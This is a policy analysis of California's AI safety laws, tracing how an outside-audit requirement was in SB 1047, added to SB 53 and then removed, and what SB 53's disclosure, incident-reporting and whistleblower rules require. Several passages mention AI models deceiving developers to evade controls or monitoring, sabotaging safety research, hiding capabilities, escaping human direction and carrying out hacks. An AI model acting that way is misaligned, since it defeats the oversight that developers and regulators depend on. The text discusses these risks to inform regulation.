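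Newsom didn't mention the audit in his veto message. He came closest when he noted that the bill would create the Board of Frontier Models, whose duties would have included approving the state's auditing rules.

Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for both going too far and not going far enough.

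### Did the audit cause the veto?

Some accounts of SB 1047 treat the audit as a main cause of the veto. The 2024 record gives this very little support.

Newsom didn't mention the audit, but that alone is weak evidence that it didn't decide the veto. He also didn't mention liability, the shutdown duty or open-weight models, which opponents had complained about for months, and he may have had reasons he didn't give. However, the reasons he gave would have applied equally to SB 1047 without the audit, since the bill would still have used the same thresholds and ignored the same differences in how people use AI.

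Newsom's reasons also resemble those in the September veto request from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies. They had argued that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow, and that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Newsom could have reached the same views independently. Of the bill's opponents, these groups came closest to his reasoning, and they did not raise the audit in their request.

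Newsom's stated reasons for the veto became harder to take entirely at face value in 2025, when he signed SB 53 with the same 10^26 threshold. Something other than the threshold must have made that bill more acceptable to him, and the lack of an audit requirement may have been one reason. But SB 53 also dropped the shutdown duty and was backed by his own expert group's report, so comparing the two bills can't show how much the audit mattered.

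The audit requirement may have added to a general impression that SB 1047 was too burdensome for developers, but nothing in the letters or the veto message shows that it decided the veto. The only major AI developer to examine the audit clause closely told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having.

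## Why did SB 53 gain an audit requirement and then lose it?

SB 53 included an outside audit requirement for about six weeks in the summer of 2025, while it was still a bill. An Assembly committee added the requirement in July, citing the governor's own experts, and lawmakers removed it at the end of August. Summaries of SB 53 often list the audit among the parts of SB 1047 that Wiener left out, which is correct for the law Newsom signed.

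### What the governor's experts recommended

Newsom's working group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They described what they thought a good bill should do but didn't endorse a specific one.

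The "trust" half of "trust but verify" depends on disclosure. The group cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as an example of what can happen without it.

Even an honest company can publish only what it knows. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, quotes the group as writing that developers alone are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". The group called third-party risk assessment "essential". Its example here was the energy industry, whose internal studies had predicted severe and possibly irreversible harm. The group thought stronger outside assessment could have given policymakers the evidence to act earlier.

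The group used "third party" to mean someone more independent than a contractor. It wrote that thousands of people were willing to look for risks in AI models, far more than any company could hire. It added that these people would have more varied backgrounds and no "commercial and contractual entanglement" with the developer.

SB 1047's auditor would have had that entanglement, because the developer would have hired it. Much of what the group described is closer to an independent rerun, or to open-ended testing by outsiders, than to a compliance audit. But the group also recommended "third-party verification mechanisms" that would let companies prove they followed best practices, and it expected companies to compete on safety if outsiders checked their disclosures. A compliance audit was therefore one way to follow the group's advice.

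The group also favored a legal "safe harbor" for outside researchers who test models in good faith, since a company can otherwise close their accounts or threaten to sue. It pointed out that many whistleblower protections cover only people who report illegal acts, so they may not cover someone who reports that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy, which may not be illegal.

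Some people who commented on the group's March draft complained that outside assessment was an immature field with no agreed standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to the models.

### How the audit got into the bill

Until July, SB 53 was a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state Senate passed it in May by 37 votes to 0. Early in July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. State Senator Scott Wiener then expanded his bill to require published safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports. His press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the changes as an application of the working group's advice and called the bill "a work in progress".

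The expanded bill still did not require an audit. A developer could choose whether to use outside assessors, but if it did, it had to disclose how much access they got before release and whether it had limited what they could say.

The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, chaired by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, heard the bill on 16 July. Its staff compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision. The RAISE Act required independent audits, which staff called "arguably the most significant difference" between the two bills. They wrote that the public shouldn't expect companies to assess themselves honestly without outside checks, just as a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams.

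Staff knew the main objection was that there were hardly any auditors. Lawmakers had already heard it about three other AI auditing bills. Staff replied that waiting for a catastrophe would help nobody except bad actors. They also argued that creating useful markets is part of a government's job, and that a future legal duty would give firms a reason to start offering audits. The committee set the start date at 2030 to give those firms about four years.

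Wiener accepted the change, and the committee approved the bill with no votes against it. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved it "despite renewed tech objections".

### What the 2030 clause required

From 1 January 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported on two things:

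- whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety and security protocol over the past year, with any substantial failures
- any places where the protocol was too unclear for the auditor to tell.

Under the 2030 clause, the auditor would have checked only whether the developer followed its own plan. This was much narrower than SB 1047's audit, which covered open-ended legal duties such as "reasonable care". The state also would not have written binding rules for auditors, which Anthropic had warned in 2024 could be used to dictate safety practices.

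Suppose the developer in the biological weapons example had promised only "rigorous testing". The auditor could have reported that the promise was impossible to check, which would have discouraged vague plans. But a company with a clear plan and badly chosen questions would still have passed. Committee staff wanted auditors who could also judge whether a developer's methods were appropriate, but the clause didn't require this judgment.

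Some details of SB 53's audit requirement improved on SB 1047. The audit team needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of AI models. The developer had to provide any materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment, but as in SB 1047, the clause didn't mention access to the model.

SB 53's audit requirement would have given the public less information than SB 1047's, which required developers to publish a redacted audit report. Under SB 53, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days, which would have been exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General's annual report would have included only anonymized information from these summaries, so readers could have learned that a developer had broken its own rules but not which one.

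The penalties were also small. An auditor who broke the rules risked at most $10,000. A developer that knowingly skipped its audit, without putting anyone in danger, risked at most $100,000 per violation, which may well have been less than the price of the audit.

### How the audit came out again

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state. On 20 August the committee put SB 53 on its suspense file, a list of costly bills it decides all at once. It approved the bill with amendments on 29 August, by 11 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Sacramento's To-Do List Before Sept. 12* (2025) listed SB 53 among the bills the committee narrowed that day.

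Lawmakers probably cut the audit about a week before the 5 September text, to which people usually date its removal. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in early September, reported that they had cut it and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million the previous Friday, 29 August. The Assembly printed those amendments on 2 September and made more on the floor three days later.

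By then the bill had changed so much that it had to go back to Bauer-Kahan's committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In a second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September, committee staff explained that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They listed the audit requirement first among the cuts. Lawmakers had also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the requirement that companies publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. A theft of model weights now counted as a critical safety incident only if it led to death or injury.

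Staff didn't say which opponents had objected to the audit or why, but they noted that the audit matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

The bill also lost some protections for outsiders who reported dangers. The July text protected contractors who did so and barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assessed their risks. The September text protected only employees. Staff pointed out that this excluded auditors and "red-teamers", the people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The bill no longer required outside checks, and outsiders who did them voluntarily had less protection if they found something alarming.

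Some of the changes made the bill stricter. Smaller companies that trained a frontier model now had to publish some basic information about it, and large developers had to review their safety frameworks every year.

### Who pressed for the cuts, and who defended the audit?

The trade groups' letters are little evidence of whether they opposed the audit requirement. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and others wrote to Wiener on 12 July, four days before the committee added the audit. Their next letter responded to the text of 5 September, which no longer included it. Neither letter, as the committee printed them, complained about audits. Any objections would have come between the two letters, and Transformer reported that companies were making their case mostly in Wiener's office instead of in public.

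The July letter does show how much influence these groups had on the rest of the bill.

| Request in the July letter | Result in the September text |
|---|---|
| Don't give the Attorney General unchecked power to decide which developers the law covers | Granted: the Department of Technology can only recommend changes |
| Leave contractors out of the definition of "employee" | Granted |
| Simplify the overlapping definitions of risk | Granted: "dangerous capabilities" became part of "catastrophic risk" |
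| Exclude public information, federal operations and minor contributions to harm | Granted, with conditions |
| Punish only intentional or reckless false statements | Partly granted: an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Accept the model cards that companies already publish | Granted |
| Allow 60 days to fix a violation | Refused |
| Focus on a model's risk instead of the developer's size | Refused: the revenue test stayed, at a higher level |

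On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Most frontier companies except Meta had already signed the European code, so the proposal would have excused most of the companies covered by SB 53 from its duties, including the audit. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that OpenAI cared much about consistent rules and suspected that it just wanted fewer bills.

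Lawmakers didn't accept this proposal, although the September text had a similar provision. It let Cal OES recognize federal rules as a substitute for parts of the law if those rules were at least as strict, but Cal OES couldn't recognize the European code.

Two super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, also launched that month, before the cuts of 29 August. Meta launched one to work in California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other, Leading the Future. The launches were a clear warning to any politician considering AI rules, but they aren't evidence that either group asked for the audit requirement to be removed.

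The audit requirement had few public defenders. Committee staff made the best case for it in July, but the bill's three sponsors, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, accepted its removal. At the hearing on 11 September, transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener described the recent changes without mentioning the audit. Nobody else mentioned it either, including Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added it.

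Encode's Adam Billen told the hearing that the last amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. That may be true of the new duties for smaller companies, but it is hard to defend for the removal of the audit requirement, since the group had called outside assessment essential.

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, after the audit requirement had been removed. The company wrote that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice "through disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. In its letter, the company neither mentioned the audit nor explained how disclosure alone would verify anything. This was a real weakness, because the working group had written that transparency was "not sufficient" by itself. Transformer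 described the remaining enforcement as "more 'trust' than 'verify'", since catching a company that broke its promises would depend largely on whistleblowers.

Other big developers kept quiet in public. Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms hadn't taken a position, and Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them.

### Passage and signing

The committee approved the bill again by 12 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it on 12 September by 59 to 7, a much wider margin than the 48 to 16 for SB 1047. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8, almost the same result as the year before.

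Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, saying that California could protect its communities while letting its AI industry thrive, and that this law struck the right balance.

### Why did lawmakers drop it?

Lawmakers may have dropped the audit requirement because it wasn't feasible, but this explanation seems weak. Auditors were in short supply, but the committee had already delayed the requirement until 2030 for that reason, and the supply hardly changed between July and the end of August. Lawmakers who were still worried could have picked a later date or let a state agency decide when enough auditors existed. A stronger argument is that AI changes so quickly that a clause written in 2025 might not have made sense by 2030, and a later legislature could always pass a new one. But nobody gave this reason at the September hearing, and it isn't in the committee's analysis.

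Cost to the state doesn't explain much either, even though the audit requirement was apparently cut in the committee responsible for costs. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) puts the Department of Justice's expenses at about $2 million a year, for eight staff who would handle reports and enforce the law. Developers would have paid for the audits, and the state would only have had to read a few summaries.

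Lobbying is a much better supported explanation. The committee attributed the cuts to opposition, and the trade groups got most of what they had requested in July. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that the law "was weakened after tech industry lobbying". However, the evidence doesn't include a document in which a particular company or trade group asks for the audit requirement to be removed.

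But lobbying doesn't explain why lawmakers gave in. They had passed SB 1047 in 2024 with a tougher audit and against louder opposition, and the July committee vote suggests that many were comfortable with SB 53's. They still had to convince Newsom. Wiener told the September hearing that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration", and Billen said the final amendments resulted from negotiations with both.

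Newsom also had reasons to listen to the industry, and Wiener had good reason to fear a second veto. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported the bill, told the *Sacramento Bee* that the governor "needs money from the tech industry". Even after the cuts, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, put the chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of September at about 75 percent.

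Some evidence counts against this explanation. Newsom hadn't mentioned the audit in his 2024 veto message, and his own experts had given the committee its best arguments for adding one. Neither Wiener nor Billen said that the governor's office had asked for the audit's removal.

Still, lobbying and the fear of a veto are compatible explanations, because companies that couldn't defeat the bill in the legislature could hope to persuade the governor. The audit requirement was also easy for Wiener to give up because it wouldn't have started until 2030. Dropping it changed nothing in the law's first four years and made SB 53 look less like the bill Newsom had vetoed. Wiener most likely dropped it to secure Newsom's signature, but confirming this would take records of the August negotiations.

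## What does SB 53 require in place of an audit?

SB 53 relies mainly on what developers disclose about themselves. A large developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and tell the state when certain things go wrong. If it doesn't follow the plan, its employees can report it and the Attorney General can sue. The table lists the duties in the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

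| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review it at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model | All frontier developers | The public | Before or at release |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | The public | Before or at release |
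| Send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warn of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | The police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours |
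| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Everyone | At all times |
| Tell safety staff about their whistleblower rights | All frontier developers | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | By a permanent notice, or in writing every year |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | The same employees | Monthly updates to the person who reported |

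A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The $500 million revenue test for large developers applies to the previous calendar year.

Outsiders can struggle to tell which companies these are, because the transparency report doesn't have to state how much computing went into a model. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classified only OpenAI as large. Brookings' estimate of five to eight companies is much higher, probably because it included companies that haven't published their computing figures.

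### The framework

A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten things:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- applying safeguards based on the test results
- reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
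- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure staff carry all this out
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight.

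According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these practices.

SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a page with no protocols isn't a framework, though a thin set of protocols would probably pass. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues against copying the law nationally. It goes a little too far in claiming that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

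Once a developer publishes a framework, its commitments are legally binding, according to METR's (2026) guide to frontier AI laws. In the biological weapons example, the state could enforce the 60 percent limit under SB 53, even though the developer set that limit itself.

This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company can hardly be seen to break a promise like "we test models as appropriate", but it can obviously break one like "we put 200 questions to every new model before release". Under the audit clause that lawmakers removed in August 2025, an auditor would have pointed out vague promises. Journalists, researchers and rival companies can now complain about them, but nobody is required to check.

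A developer can also remove a commitment from its framework. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries that a company could quickly drop an important commitment this way. Having to justify the change in public may discourage some companies, but the law doesn't require a good justification.

### What the public can read

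Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report covers only the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, so readers can't tell from it whether the model is dangerous.

Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. They can put all this in a model card or system card, the technical document that most of them already publish with a new model.

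The law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. The developer in the example could report its 48 percent score, or write only that the model stayed below its limit for biological risk. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted version of any passage they black out, but unlike SB 1047, it doesn't generally require them to keep test records.

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one. Giving an outside firm access mainly to evaluate the model doesn't trigger the requirement either.

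### What the state receives

SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. Developers use their own models to write software and do research, and a model with access to the company's systems might get around the controls on it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports.

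A developer has to summarize "any assessment" it makes of internal risks, but the law doesn't specify how often it must make one. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. That secrecy is understandable, since trade groups had warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries. But the law requires Cal OES to review only developers' incident reports, not these summaries.

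Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

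Only the last kind can occur without anyone getting hurt or losing property. Even if a model stole $900 million on its own, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because the loss would be below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, September 2026) reported that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law and that Wiener called this a mistake.

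The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, but the law lets developers amend a report later. If life is in imminent danger, the developer must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours and, according to the committee's analysis, still report to Cal OES within 15 days.

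Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, although Cal OES doesn't have to review what they send. Starting in 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents that doesn't name companies. It can also share individual incident reports with them, other state agencies or the federal government. LawAI points out that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change anything.

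### False statements and fines

The ban on false statements is the only part of SB 53 that directly concerns whether a developer's documents are true. It covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk and large developers' statements about following their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

That exemption is fair to honest companies, but it also protects some careless ones. Suppose an executive approves a report stating that staff ran every promised test, relying on a manager's word rather than the test logs an auditor would have checked. If it was reasonable to believe the manager, the statement might not break the ban even if it was wrong.

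Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, which depends on how serious the violation is and can be at most $1 million per violation. The trade groups called that maximum excessive for a possible "paperwork error". For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share.

A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic information and report incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers.

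In one respect, SB 53 is tougher than the bill Newsom vetoed. The Attorney General can seek a fine from a large developer that violated its own framework, even if the violation caused no harm or imminent danger.

### Employees as the main check

SB 53 relies heavily on employees to reveal violations. Under California's general whistleblower law, any employee can report a suspected violation to a government agency or a supervisor, and the employer can't legally retaliate. That law now covers violations of SB 53, so LawAI concludes that any employee can report a company for ignoring its framework or lying about it.

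SB 53 gives extra rights to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company hasn't broken the law. LawAI warns that it's unclear who belongs to this group, which could include everyone who works on information security or only a few people on a safety team.

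The law bans contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can also award the employee's legal fees.

Large developers must have an internal channel where covered employees can report problems anonymously. The developer must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

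There are some serious gaps:

- SB 53 leaves out contractors, whereas the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered them and even unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.
- A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. LawAI fears that employees who can't calculate this will keep quiet.
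- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee who sues can also win damages.
- The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that SB 53 doesn't specify whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This seems a minor problem, because the law lets covered employees use the state Attorney General's hotline. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

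Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing who is protected. "Illusion" is too strong, since any employee can report a broken framework. But the law leaves out contractors, some of whom are among the people most likely to notice a bad test, because AI companies often hire them to attack and evaluate their models.

### Where outside assessors remain

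SB 53 requires developers to address third-party assessment in two documents. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and the transparency report must summarize the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

SB 53's rules on frameworks and transparency reports don't require a developer to use third-party evaluators. A company could probably comply by stating in its framework that it relies on its own staff, and in each transparency report that no third-party evaluators were involved. It might not want customers and journalists to read that, which gives it some reason to use them.

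If a developer's framework promises an outside assessment of every new model, that promise is as binding as any other in the framework. But the developer still chooses the assessor, the questions and the amount of access. The July 2025 version of the bill required developers to disclose how much access assessors got, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. The final text requires developers to disclose only the "extent" of assessors' involvement, so a developer could name a respected testing firm without mentioning that the firm had access to the model for only two days.

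Companies that sell in Europe may use outside evaluators anyway. METR explains that the European Union's code of practice calls for independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code, which recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model. California's law does not require a large developer to use outside evaluators, but it would require the developer to disclose their involvement.

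### What replaced each part of the auditor's job?

SB 1047's auditor would have had five main functions. SB 53 has a partial substitute for each.

| SB 1047 auditor's function | Nearest substitute in SB 53 | What is left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Checking compliance every year | The developer must follow its framework, and employees can report it if it doesn't | Nobody outside the company has to look for violations |
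| Testing internal controls | The framework describes the controls, and officers and directors see internal complaints every quarter | No outsider checks whether the controls work |
| Publishing findings | The transparency report summarizes the developer's own tests and results | The developer writes the report and doesn't have to list the steps it missed |
| Informing the Attorney General | Employees can send tips, and Cal OES can pass on incident reports | The Attorney General gets no regular report and no right under SB 53 to see unredacted documents on request |
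| Certifying by signature | The developer must not make false or misleading statements | No named person vouches for the results, and the ban exempts reasonable mistakes |

The compliance row matters most. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so the state may catch only fairly egregious cases. It also quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough."

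SB 53 doesn't require a signature, and that omission matters more than it may seem. SB 1047 would have required signatures from both the auditor and a senior executive, along with a description of how the executive had checked the company's compliance. An executive who has to sign such a statement will probably ask to see the test results first. Lawmakers could have kept the executive's signature without requiring an audit, at very little cost.

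### A developer skips a test

Suppose the developer from the biological weapons example promises in its framework to put its 200 questions to every new or substantially modified model before release. In June 2026 it finishes a major update, just after a competitor has released a better model. The old version scored 48 percent, and managers expect the new one to score about the same, so they release it without running the test. (The company and events are again invented.)

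If a developer skipped a test that its safety plan required, an auditor under SB 1047 could have asked for the test log and found that there wasn't one. Skipping the test also violates SB 53, because the developer didn't follow its own framework, but the state has to find out without an auditor.

The transparency report is the most obvious place to look. If the developer admits there that it skipped the test, the Attorney General has a case. More likely, the report describes the company's other tests and omits biology, or says vaguely that the company "considered" biological risk and found it acceptable. A researcher who compared the report with the framework might notice the omission, but the vague statement would be much harder to question. If the company made up a score of 47 percent, it would also break the ban on false statements, but no outsider could tell from the report that the score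 was false.

The developer might also claim that the update wasn't a substantial modification. If that were true, the developer wouldn't have to run the test or publish a transparency report. Its framework has to explain how it decides what counts as a substantial modification, but the developer writes that explanation itself.

Cal OES probably wouldn't find out either. A skipped test isn't a critical safety incident, so the developer doesn't have to report it. If staff also use the new model internally, the developer might mention it in the next quarterly summary, but Cal OES has no duty to compare that summary with the framework.

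The remaining safeguard is that employees who know about a lapse can report it. Suppose a biologist on the testing team notices that nobody ran the 200 questions in June and reports it through the internal channel. The company has to send the biologist monthly updates and inform its officers and directors within the quarter, and they might order the test. But the biologist may not stay anonymous for long, because only a handful of people would have known. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify the person who reported.

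The biologist could instead call the Attorney General's hotline, which must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The law would protect an employee who had reasonable cause to believe the company had violated its framework. A biologist who worked for an outside testing firm could make the same call, but would have no protection under SB 53 if the developer then canceled the firm's contract.

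After the tip, the Attorney General still needs evidence. SB 53 doesn't entitle the office to the company's test records, so the office would have to use its general investigative powers or demand the records in a lawsuit. The developer might argue that it had dropped the test from its framework a week before the release and still had time to publish the change. It's unclear whether the law lets a developer rely on a change it hasn't published yet.

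If the Attorney General wins, the developer owes up to $1 million for breaking its framework, and perhaps up to another $1 million for a misleading transparency report. If nobody discloses what happened, the state might not learn about the model until the model has contributed to a catastrophe. The developer would then have 15 days to send Cal OES its short statement, which wouldn't have to mention the test.

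## What has SB 53's first year shown?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the public evidence on how the law has worked comes from disputes about OpenAI, so that evidence is a poor guide to how other developers have behaved. They may have drawn fewer disputes because they kept their promises or because fewer people were checking.

The audit clause that lawmakers cut in August 2025 would not have affected these disputes, because its audits weren't due to start until 2030. SB 1047 is a better comparison, since its annual audits would have started on the day SB 53 took effect.

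### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI thinks a model at that level could help someone do significant damage through hacking, especially if they automate it or use it at scale.

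About a week later, the Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking this framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

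OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the safeguards. It interpreted the framework as requiring them only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

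OpenAI had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

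OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a policy, because a model that can only work alone for short periods has fewer chances to sabotage anything. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report for the model it was releasing. The Midas Project argued that the company should have cleared up any confusion beforehand, and SB 53 would have let OpenAI amend the framework first.

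The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

The Midas Project built its case from documents OpenAI had published. SB 53 worked well in that respect, because an outsider could compare a company's legally binding promise with its conduct. An annual audit would have been slower, since an auditor hired in January 2026 would probably not have reported until early 2027.

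But the published documents couldn't settle the dispute. An auditor could have asked for internal records showing when OpenAI's staff adopted their reading of the rule. The company's account would be fairly convincing if they had adopted it months before the release, but much less so if they had adopted it that week. Under the 2030 clause, auditors would also have had to list any parts of a developer's plan that were too unclear to check, and this rule was an obvious candidate because OpenAI itself called it ambiguous.

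### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. It promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

- offensive hacking
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, meaning that a model escapes human direction.

For each kind, OpenAI would give the model a risk tier from one to three, and each tier would bring its own safeguards.

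Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published no tiers for any of them, and the system cards didn't mention the tiers or contain sections matching the four kinds of risk. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

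OpenAI had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework. It gave Astra that framework's highest cybersecurity rating, "critical", which is for models that can carry out advanced cyberattacks on their own. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger OpenAI had been warning about that summer.

OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". The company seems to see the newer document as a guide for regulators rather than a separate set of promises. This is a weak defense, because OpenAI commits in that document to assigning tiers, and SB 53 requires developers to follow whatever they publish. Tyler Johnston, founder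 of the Midas Project, pointed out that the company had chosen the rules itself.

This allegation is stronger than the February one because it doesn't depend on a disputed reading. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally and left them out of the system cards, or never assigned them. If it left them out, it would probably still have a compliance problem, since SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments and the results when they release a model. If it never assigned them, that would be worse, because OpenAI would not have done the assessment it promised. An auditor could have found out by asking for the June model's four tiers.

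If a court treated each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

The Midas Project made its allegation less than three months after the June preview, again faster than an annual report would have been. An outsider can notice that a tier is missing by reading the documents, but if OpenAI had published a tier that was too low, that outsider would have had nothing to check it against.

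### The attack that SB 53 didn't cover

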